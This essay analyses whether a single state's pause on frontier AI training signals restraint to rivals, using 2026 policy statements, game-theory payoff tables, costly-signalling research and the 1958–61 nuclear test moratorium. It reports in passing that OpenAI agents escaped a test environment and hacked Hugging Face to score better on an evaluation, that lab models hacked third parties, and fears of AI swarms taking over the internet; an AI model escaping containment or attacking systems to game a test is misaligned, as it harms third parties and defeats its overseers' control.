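# Unilateral national AI moratoria: a signal of restraint or a gift to rival states?

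## What is a unilateral AI moratorium, and who is arguing about it?

A unilateral AI moratorium is a halt or cap that one state imposes on its own developers' frontier AI training without a matching commitment from other states. Frontier training means training models more capable than any that exist. The debate is mostly about whether the United States, whose companies build the strongest models, should hold back while China does not. Supporters hope that Beijing will see how much the United States is giving up, conclude that its restraint is sincere, and respond with restraint of its own. Opponents expect China to use the time to catch up and some researchers and money to leave for countries without such a rule.

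Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model. It comes before deployment, when the developer runs the finished model for its users. A moratorium on frontier training does not restrict deployment, so a country under one could keep selling and using every model it already had, and could train as many weaker ones as it liked. Because the frontier is measured worldwide, a developer who is behind can train up to the leader's level without doing any frontier training. If China copied an American moratorium word for word, its companies could still catch up with the leader before the rule stopped them.

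### What a restriction can look like

A full halt is the easiest form to state, but even that needs a defined scope. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) writes that a pause by a single company could cover only frontier training runs, or also small-scale research aimed at making models more capable. A legislature would face the same choice. Under the narrower version, developers could keep testing ideas on small models and save whatever works, so the first large run after the halt might produce a large jump in capability.

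A cap allows training up to a limit, which can be set on compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses, or on capability, what the finished model can do. Inspectors can roughly estimate compute before a training run starts. Capability is closer to what people fear, but developers mostly learn what a model can do by building and testing it, which is late to enforce a limit. A fixed compute limit, however, becomes looser over time as better algorithms get more out of the same amount of calculation.

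In 2026 the dominant term in the debate became "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models without necessarily stopping all training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing lets training go on. Under his proposal, companies take enough time to align their models (roughly, to make them reliably do what their developers intend), and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought uses pacing to mean running frontier research below its top speed while deployment continues, for instance by capping the compute that labs use for research. A national compute cap is therefore both a form of pacing and a moratorium in the sense used here, whereas a rule that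 lets every training run go ahead after a safety check is pacing but hardly a moratorium.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the industry's preference for slowing AI development rather than stopping it to fatalism. He says the industry believes that if a technology can be invented, someone will eventually invent it, so an indefinite pause is impractical. Slowing development still seems possible. This argument works against an indefinite pause but has much less force against a six-month one.

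Restrictions also differ in when they end. A law can name a date, tie the end to an event such as a finding that the next generation of models is safe to build, or leave the matter open. It can also make the end depend on what the rival does, and two different promises tend to get confused here. "We will stop if you stop" is an offer rather than a moratorium, because it halts nothing until the other side acts. "We have stopped, and we will start again unless you follow" is a unilateral moratorium with a condition attached. Irving defends the second kind for companies, with staff moved to alignment and product work while the pause lasts. He doubts that the first kind is easier to ask for, even though it requires no immediate halt, because a company that makes such a promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies seldom do.

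### One company, one country, or a treaty

Much of the 2026 argument conflates a pause by one company with a pause by one country. Company pauses have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. The think tank Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, reports that both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. A company can define a pause to suit its own teams and end it whenever it likes, while its domestic competitors keep working.

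A national rule removes that last difficulty because it binds all domestic competitors at once. It may also be the only lawful way to get some kinds of restraint. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. But a national rule cannot bind anyone abroad. That requires a treaty or a looser bargain in which each side commits itself and can check on the other, and the restraint is then no longer unilateral.

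No state seems to have halted frontier training by law yet. The evidence is fairly good for the United States, because Amodei was still offering an early outline of what a law might contain at the end of November 2026. The claim is less certain for other countries, since it is based on the absence of such cases from reporting on the dispute, not on a search of every country's laws.

The US government intervened in 2026 by restricting access to models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay and split up its release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a secret, de facto licensing system. A developer that may not release a model can still train it and use it in-house to help build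 the next one. The controls show that even a US government reluctant to regulate will restrain its own companies when it is worried enough, but they don't show whether it would stop a training run.

### The dispute of 2026

Calls to pause AI go back at least to an open letter of 2023. Amodei saw little value in them at the time. He argued that nobody could say how to use the extra months, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own and so offered little to study. By the summer of 2026 that objection had weakened. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process known as recursive self-improvement.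 On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score better on an evaluation.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the whole text and counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Their companies both endorsed it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They say each company "and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally. Some signatories interpreted "international" fairly narrowly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of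 strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a pause on 8 September, a few days before the essay that people now tend to compare his remarks with. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. The Center for American Progress pointed out that this refusal depends on a prediction about China. Chinese cooperation might therefore change the American answer, or the administration might find another reason to refuse.

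Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared on 12 September and gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in building its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and why.

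The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

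*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay also called on Washington to keep advanced chips from China. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that frontier AI development needed pacing.

On 13 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium. ChinaTechNews.com's *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Johnson did not oppose guardrails, and pointed out that the companies could halt their own work at any time, according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. That point is slightly at odds with his warning, since a voluntary halt by all the leading American labs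 would give China the same opening as a compulsory one. The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development, and in the remarks that Phifer quotes he did not make it conditional on what China did.

President Trump objected on different grounds from Bessent and Johnson. In MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he said the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen. If China stopped, that might change the mind of someone who thinks the danger is real but opposes a pause because they expect China to continue, but it would give people who think the danger is mostly invented no reason to want one.

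On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe development seems possible. It also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On 6 December, Amodei said that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026), *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*. Amodei put the chance of China joining at "very low" and added that "we should try". Amodei considers a different slowdown more realistic, in which democracies restrain themselves and constrain China, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.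 Anthropic had meanwhile announced some slowing of its own, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next.

A smaller group thinks that the United States should go first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered Amodei's second essay the day after it appeared. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. If the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it can without losing. Parrack argues for a milder version of going first, on the grounds that America's advantage in compute means it can pace development even if China does not join.

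Amodei and Lifland both want the United States to act before China has agreed to anything. Amodei rejects a unilateral pause, but if Congress passed the kind of speed limits he proposes, it would slow American developers without any commitment from China. I suspect the two disagree more about how much time safety needs than about China. Amodei talks of a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough and a deal with China will probably be necessary. On that estimate, a pause is useful mainly as the opening move of a negotiation. Bessent and Johnson treat any pause as a loss and do not discuss its length.

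### Two games

Commentators often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called the labs' position a classic case and extended the comparison to countries, since everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI the same way, each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

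But this description fits two different games, and a unilateral moratorium has very different prospects in each. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by advancing no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. To illustrate the difference, here are some invented payoffs for China as the rival, with the United States as the leader. Higher numbers mean outcomes China prefers.

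| What the two states do | Rival's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Rival's payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |
| Leader pauses, rival advances | 5 | 3 |
| Leader advances, rival pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Both advance | 2 | 2 |

The two games differ only in the row where the leader pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival then gets 4 for pausing and 5 for advancing, so it advances. In the assurance game, it gets 4 for pausing and 3 for advancing, so it pauses. If the leader advances, the rival in either game gets 0 for pausing and 2 for advancing, so it advances. A unilateral moratorium is therefore a gift to the rival in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game the rival pauses too, provided it believes the moratorium is real and will last.

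Let *p* be the probability the rival assigns to the leader holding back. In the assurance game, a rival that pauses gets 4 if the leader holds back and nothing if it does not, so pausing is worth 4*p* on average. Advancing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation requires *p* to be greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so no amount of confidence in the leader would make pausing the better choice.

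The two-thirds threshold comes from invented payoffs and is not an estimate for Beijing, but in real cases too, the threshold rises as advancing alone becomes more valuable to the rival. If advancing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 3, the rival would need to be four-fifths sure of the leader's restraint, and at 4 it would need certainty. A rival that places a high value on getting ahead alone is therefore hard to reassure well before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of losing control of its own systems makes a rival easier to reassure, because it lowers the value of getting ahead.

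Bessent's statement in the autumn that "the Chinese won't pause" is always true in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game it is true only as long as Beijing expects the Americans to carry on. A Treasury Secretary who announces that America cannot pause gives Beijing a good reason to expect that. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, comes close to describing the assurance game in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), arguing that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This could help in either game, because binding brakes would raise each side's confidence in the other and make advancing alone less attractive.

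Two states can both have the preferences of the assurance game and still race. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe. The other responds in kind, and both end up worse off although neither wanted a contest. A training run that Washington regards as insurance against China can look like a bid for dominance to Beijing, and a Chinese run can look the same to Washington.

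## When does a costly pause tell a rival something?

Neither government can escape the security dilemma just by explaining itself. American officials could promise never to use advanced AI against China, but officials who planned to break that promise would make it too. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk, because making them requires no sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that sustained diplomacy still gives a rival some evidence about American aims, though far too little when the rival fears for its survival.

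A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would find it too expensive to imitate. If a pause cost the United States a hundred billion dollars, but a government seeking domination would willingly pay the same, Beijing would learn nothing about American intentions from the expense. To interpret a pause, Beijing needs to know how much more likely a sincere government is to pause than an insincere one.

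### How far a pause should change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival is 40% confident that the leader is sincere, meaning that if it pauses, it will stay paused. Otherwise the leader is exploitative and will resume once the rival has stopped. Sincere leaders pause half the time, since good intentions don't always get through a legislature, and exploitative leaders pause 10% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

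Of 100 possible leaders, 40 might be sincere and 60 exploitative. If 20 of the sincere leaders and six of the exploitative ones pause, a rival that sees a pause should raise its confidence that the leader is sincere from 40% to 77% (20 of 26). If 40% of the exploitative leaders paused instead, or 24 of them, the rival's confidence would rise only to 45% (20 of 44).

With the payoffs used earlier for the assurance game, the rival should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other state will keep holding back. The table shows the rival's average payoff from each choice.

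| What the rival has seen | Confidence in the leader | Holding back | Advancing, assurance game | Advancing, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 40% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| A pause that 10% of exploitative leaders would copy | 77% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| A pause that 40% of exploitative leaders would copy | 45% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Proof of sincerity | 100% | 4 | 3 | 5 |

In the assurance game, the pause that few exploitative leaders would copy is enough to make holding back the rival's better choice, but the pause that many would copy is not, even if the leader gives up just as much. A rival that starts out 40% confident that the leader is sincere reaches two-thirds confidence only if sincere leaders are at least three times as likely to pause as exploitative ones. If the rival starts at 20%, sincere leaders must be at least eight times as likely to pause.

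In the prisoner's dilemma, advancing is better in every row. A perfectly convincing pause only assures such a rival that it can advance unopposed.

A rival also learns something when a leader doesn't pause. With the first set of numbers, 74 of the hundred leaders don't pause, and 20 of those are sincere. A rival that expected a pause and saw none should therefore lower its confidence in the leader's sincerity to 27%.

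Even a sincere pause may not last, because the government that began it can lose an election. If successors would cancel one sincere pause in five, a 77% chance of sincerity means only a 62% chance of continued restraint, and the rival does better to advance.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Most work on costly signals between states starts from the distinction Fearon (1997) draws in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* between sinking costs and tying hands. Leaders sink costs by paying at once for something like a troop mobilisation. They tie their hands by making a promise that will hurt them later if they break it, typically because voters who heard it will punish them. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by restricting their own choices.

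In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that real leaders don't always behave this way. The model was also mainly about threats, where a state wants to look willing to fight, while a state that pauses AI training wants to look unwilling to exploit its strength.

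Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's distinction combines two questions, whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Separating them gives four types of cost, two of which Quek added. A sender incurs instalment costs in the future whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs now but can recover some of them by keeping its commitment.

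*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies all four types to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), licensing rules (sunk costs), long-term accounting for the chips in data centres (instalments) and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs). A training pause could include all four.

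| Type of cost | When the state pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | Form it could take in a training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Cancelled training runs and lead already lost |
| Tied hands | Later | The state pays only if it breaks its word | A law or public pledge that makes resuming politically expensive |
| Instalment | Later | None, once the state is committed | More lead lost each month, and the upkeep of an inspection system |
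| Reducible | Now | The state recovers some of it by keeping its word | Refitting data centres and retraining staff for work that the pause allows |

Most of the leader's losses from a pause come in instalments. On the first day the leader has lost almost nothing, and the rival has only a plan to judge. After six months, the leader has lost six months of frontier training, which is much better evidence than a plan, but the rival has also had six months to catch up. Quek distinguishes instalments that a sender cannot escape from those it might stop, and points out that the second kind may need the support of tied hands, meaning a commitment that would hurt the sender to break. A pause that a president could end with a signature is clearly the second kind.

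The sunk cost of a pause may be smaller than it looks. Companies can use the chips that would have trained the next model to serve paying customers instead, and a narrow rule would let small-scale research continue.

Tied hands depend on somebody being willing to punish the leader for backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) describes this punishment as "audience costs", which grow as a public confrontation goes on. Other scholars doubt that these costs often matter. Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which Quek cites, found little evidence that they were crucial in any of them. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) adds that when audience costs do arise, the public tends to have already favoured a hard line and pressed its leader to make the threat.

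A public like that would punish an American president more readily for pausing AI development than for resuming it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A pause might hold better than other promises to foreigners if voters wanted it for their own safety, because a president who ended it would also be breaking a promise to the voters.

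Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory. The threat cost that country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. With sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, readers found the threat no more believable at a cost of 2 than at 0, but more believable at 10. With reducible costs, they found it more believable at each increase. This is only weak evidence about AI pauses, because members of the American public judging a threat are a poor stand-in for Chinese officials judging restraint, but it suggests that a token pause could earn no credit at all.

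### How large should the first step be?

Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance fits a pause more closely, because it deals with two states that may both be trustworthy but cannot be sure of each other. The central result of his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

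In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain how this works in Kydd's two-round game. Trustworthy players have the preferences of the assurance game, and untrustworthy players have those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. They choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, see the result, and then play again, usually for higher stakes.

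Trustworthy and untrustworthy players lose equally if they cooperate and the other side cheats. But an untrustworthy player who cooperates also gives up the gain from cheating, which a trustworthy player doesn't want, so the trustworthy player is always a little more willing to take the risk. If the first-round stakes are very low, untrustworthy players cooperate too and wait to cheat when the stakes are higher, so cooperating doesn't show who is trustworthy. If the first-round stakes are too high, even trustworthy players don't dare to cooperate. Kydd showed that, however deep the initial mistrust, there are intermediate stakes at which only trustworthy players cooperate.

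Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game for small sums of money. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was only slightly better than chance as a sign of trustworthiness. When the first round was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round's relative value was between these two levels, as Kydd predicted.

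They still cooperated much less than the theory predicted. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Mistrust was a serious obstacle in the laboratory, even though the students could lose at most a dollar, whereas Kydd had argued that it only changes how large the first step should be.

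Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait would count as a low-stakes move, because a company that meant to race could easily accept the delay. An open-ended halt to all American frontier training might be far too large. Kydd's approach also requires the first round to be smaller than the last. If a lead of a few months could settle the contest permanently, as some people in the field believe, there may be no small first step that still involves a sacrifice.

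A country without a frontier programme gives up almost nothing by announcing a moratorium, because it has no training runs to cancel. A sincere government and an exploitative one could therefore be equally likely to announce one. If 40 of 100 such governments are sincere and 90% of each kind announce a moratorium, the announcements come from 36 sincere governments and 54 exploitative ones. A rival that saw a 40% chance of sincerity before the announcement would still see a 40% chance afterwards. Such a country could send a more informative signal by giving up something it does have, such as a foreign company's planned data centre. A Chinese ban on frontier training would also be a weak signal while China's developers are behind.

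### A promise not to exploit a lead

A rival has to judge what a pause means as well as whether it is sincere. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises two complications for anyone who wants to signal good intentions in AI: how hard the signal is to fake, and how its meaning can change with context. The obvious way to fake a pause is to train in secret. But even a pause known to be real could be read in at least three ways: as a promise not to exploit a lead, as a sign that the state has seen something dangerous, or as a sign that it is falling behind or divided at home.

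Patell and Guest take up the first of these without asking anyone to pause. They worry that a foreign government might expect American AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against every other state indefinitely, and might start a war to prevent this. By restraint, they mean that the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had AI that made this easy. They deliberately leave aside proposals to avoid building such AI.

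A promise of restraint limits how a state uses its AI systems, whereas a moratorium limits which systems it acquires. The United States can promise restraint without giving up any of its lead, but China has to trust that promise just when the United States has become strong enough to ignore it. With a moratorium, China can wait to see whether training has stopped, and still has time to respond if it resumes. A promise of restraint also does nothing to prevent accidents such as an AI system escaping human control, because it covers only how the system's owners would use it.

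Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making the promise credible. Penalties that look severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Governments also change, and so do the people in them, perhaps especially once domination comes within reach. In their model, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. A rival that considered domination twenty times worse than war would tolerate a risk of at most 5%.

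They also show that sunk costs cannot solve the problem. Let *c* be the cost of a war to the United States, *V* what an aggressive United States would gain from using its advantage, and *m* the cost of a signal that persuades the rival not to attack. A restrained United States sends the signal if it costs less than war, so *m* must be below *c*. An aggressive United States avoids the war and also gains *V*, so it sends the signal whenever *m* is below *c* + *V*. If war costs 10 and domination is worth 20, the restrained government will accept a cost of up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 30. The aggressive government will therefore accept any cost that the restrained one would.

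A government that ties its hands faces a penalty if it breaks its promise. If that penalty is at least as large as *V*, even an aggressive government keeps its word, and the rival is safe without learning which kind of government it faces, but a penalty that large is hard to find.

The proof about sunk costs applies only partly to a pause. It assumes that paying *m* leaves the advantage untouched, but a long pause uses up the lead, which is worth more to a government that plans to dominate others than to one that doesn't. It also assumes that a government that sends no signal gets attacked, but when a government doesn't pause, the race usually just continues. A long pause could therefore separate the two kinds of government even where wasting money could not. A short pause, with algorithm research still running, might use up so little of the lead that an aggressive government would happily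 accept it in exchange for China's stopping.

For the near term, Patell and Guest propose a package of commitments:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that describe how their models should behave, and hardware could eventually keep some threatening capabilities out of AI systems.
- The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and set strict rules for its own use of AI.
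- The Pentagon could stop using the waivers that keep details of its most secret programmes from most of Congress, at least for weapons that AI helped to create.
- Congress could gain more control over first strikes and covert action.

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or a mechanism that automatically locks or destroys important American assets after an American first strike. The chips are a reducible cost, since the United States could still use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these mechanisms today.

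They are more hopeful about a rival that is merely worried. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Each doubt reduces the reassurance China needs. The same doubts would help a pause work, because it would only have to persuade a rival that was already close to being reassured.

### A pause as an alarm

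If the message is that American developers have found something dangerous, the rival can ask whether the danger applies to its own systems without having to judge American character. Suppose it then lowers its estimate of the value of advancing by one point, whatever the leader does. In the assurance game, the confidence it needs in order to hold back falls from two-thirds to one-third, so the original 40% is enough. If it lowered its estimate by two points, holding back would be better even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as there was any chance that the leader would hold back too.

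That case is favourable because the rival fears only its own systems. If it also learns that the leader's systems could harm it, holding back while the leader advances becomes worse too. Subtracting one point from the rival's payoff for that outcome raises the threshold in the assurance game to one-half. The warning still helps, but the rival again needs some trust in the leader.

Some AI safety advocates make a similar argument about companies. They say that if a leading developer stopped training, it would give up so much money and such a strong position that people could no longer dismiss its warnings as marketing. Foreign governments, and legislators who had ignored the danger, would want to know what the company had seen. On this view, a pause could do a lot of good even if every competitor kept training, because its main effect would be political.

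The strength of this argument depends on what the company publishes. If it pauses with only a vague statement about safety, others may suspect that it has run into technical trouble or wants regulation that would stop its competitors from advancing. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with little explanation beyond a complaint about his candour, and he was back within days. Critics of the alarm argument conclude that a company would have to persuade others mainly with specific evidence, frightening enough to convince specialists at other companies.

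Critics also object that after a pause, staff may leave for competitors, and a company that loses revenue may no longer be able to afford the computing power for safety research. They add that governments move slowly. In the critics' stricter version of a useful pause, the company first tries every fix it can think of, then has outside evaluators check the results, and finds out whether other labs have the same problem before it goes public.

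The events of July 2026 seem to support the critics, since Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face in his September essay as a reason to slow down. But the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer were brief, so they don't show what would happen if a leader stopped indefinitely.

A government that paused AI development would face the same demand for evidence and a harder choice about how much to release. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* mentions the tension between transparency and security as one of the trade-offs of costly signals. A detailed account of a dangerous capability might also help a rival build it. Even without details, a rival could take the government's alarm as a sign that the capability exists and is powerful. Patell and Guest raise this concern about some of their own proposals, warning that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons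 are coming and so intensify the competition the rules were meant to reduce.

### A pause as a sign of weakness

The rival may also conclude that the leader had little choice. A government might pause because its developers were losing ground anyway, or because one faction had briefly defeated another. In either case, the rival could not count on the restraint lasting and might see the pause as a good time to push ahead.

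This possibility weakens even a fairly convincing signal. Suppose that 40 of the hundred leaders are sincere, 40 are exploitative and 20 are weak or divided. As before, half of the sincere leaders and a tenth of the exploitative ones pause. So do 80% of the weak or divided ones, but none of them keeps it up. That makes 20 sincere pauses, four exploitative ones and 16 from weakness. A pause therefore raises the rival's confidence that a leader is sincere only from 40% to 50%, and in the assurance game the rival should still advance.

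CSET observes that some signals are unintentional, and that officials can misinterpret signals if they lack the context to judge another country's capabilities. It also thinks that governments and companies are more credible when their messages are compatible. In the autumn of 2026, American messages conflicted. The heads of the leading labs were asking for a slowdown, and the President and the Treasury Secretary dismissed the idea. If Congress had forced a moratorium on that administration, Beijing would have had good reason to expect the next budget fight or election to end it.

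If a state pauses while it is clearly ahead, rivals have less reason to suspect that it is falling behind. But a state with a year's lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, so it could easily use a short pause to fake restraint. If its lead were only three months, the same pause would be a real sacrifice, but rivals could more easily mistake it for defeat.

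## What happened when states held back weapons first?

Kydd's advice to open with a step of intermediate size had a forerunner in the early 1960s, when the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War start "an arms race in reverse" by making a series of small concessions without waiting for a treaty. The method became known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

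Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted six rules from Osgood's 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. The state that moves first should announce each step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some form. It should vary the steps among areas such as science, trade and weapons. It should continue for a considerable time even without a reply, but take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

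Osgood didn't want the initiator to leave itself defenceless. Bidgood, in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), notes that Osgood's longer 1980 list of conditions put much more weight on protecting the initiator from a rival that cheats. Bidgood also cites Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies. Wheeler warns that a rival that returns small favours may not be trustworthy when the stakes are higher, and that the temptation to cheat grows with each round.

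In *Arms Control without Treaties?*, Bunn and Holloway (1998) give an example of a checkable step. They imagine a government that takes 50 warheads off its missiles in plain view of its rival's satellites, says that more will follow, and invites similar steps. They contrast GRIT with tit-for-tat, in which the initiator makes one cooperative move and then copies the rival's moves, and with conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator says exactly what it wants in return and won't continue without it.

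In a laboratory experiment, an unconditional promise to cooperate worked better than a conditional one. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had 48 people play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted opponent, which cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some players received a note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a GRIT note, which promised cooperation outright because that would earn both players the most points. A third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the GRIT note increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

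This is consistent with the earlier point that no amount of reassurance helps in a prisoner's dilemma, because that point was about a single round. Suppose a leader pauses, then resumes as soon as the rival cheats. With the payoffs used earlier, a rival that advances in both of two rounds gets 7 (5 + 2), while a rival that pauses in both gets 8 (4 + 4). A rival that pauses first and cheats in the second round gets 9 (4 + 5), so cooperation is most secure when nobody knows which round will be the last.

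Unlike governments, the players had no generals, voters or allies to satisfy. Bunn and Holloway cite studies of real diplomacy in which GRIT also worked much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because one friendly act without a request wasn't enough to overcome the rival's bureaucratic inertia. But their own survey of the Cold War finds that conditional reciprocity succeeded most often.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

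At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers kept testing. Fear of radioactive fallout was spreading, and the announcement put Washington under great political pressure (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

The Americans and the British first wanted to know whether anyone could detect a secret test. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests before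 a joint halt began that autumn, about seven months after the Soviet announcement.

Each side stopped testing for almost three years but kept its existing weapons. In March 1958, before the moratorium began, a US government panel called the Ad Hoc Working Group on ending nuclear tests sent the White House a report with a CIA appendix on how a moratorium would affect Soviet weapons.

The negotiators in Geneva never agreed on inspections. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. It cited the tests of France, which had started testing in 1960 and was not part of the moratorium. Kennedy ordered underground tests later that month, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

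Khrushchev had abandoned the moratorium rather than secretly cheated on it, but American officials still felt deceived. More than twenty years later, many in the Reagan administration were determined "never to be taken in again", in the words of the former ambassador Jack Matlock (quoted in Bidgood and Revill, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, 2026).

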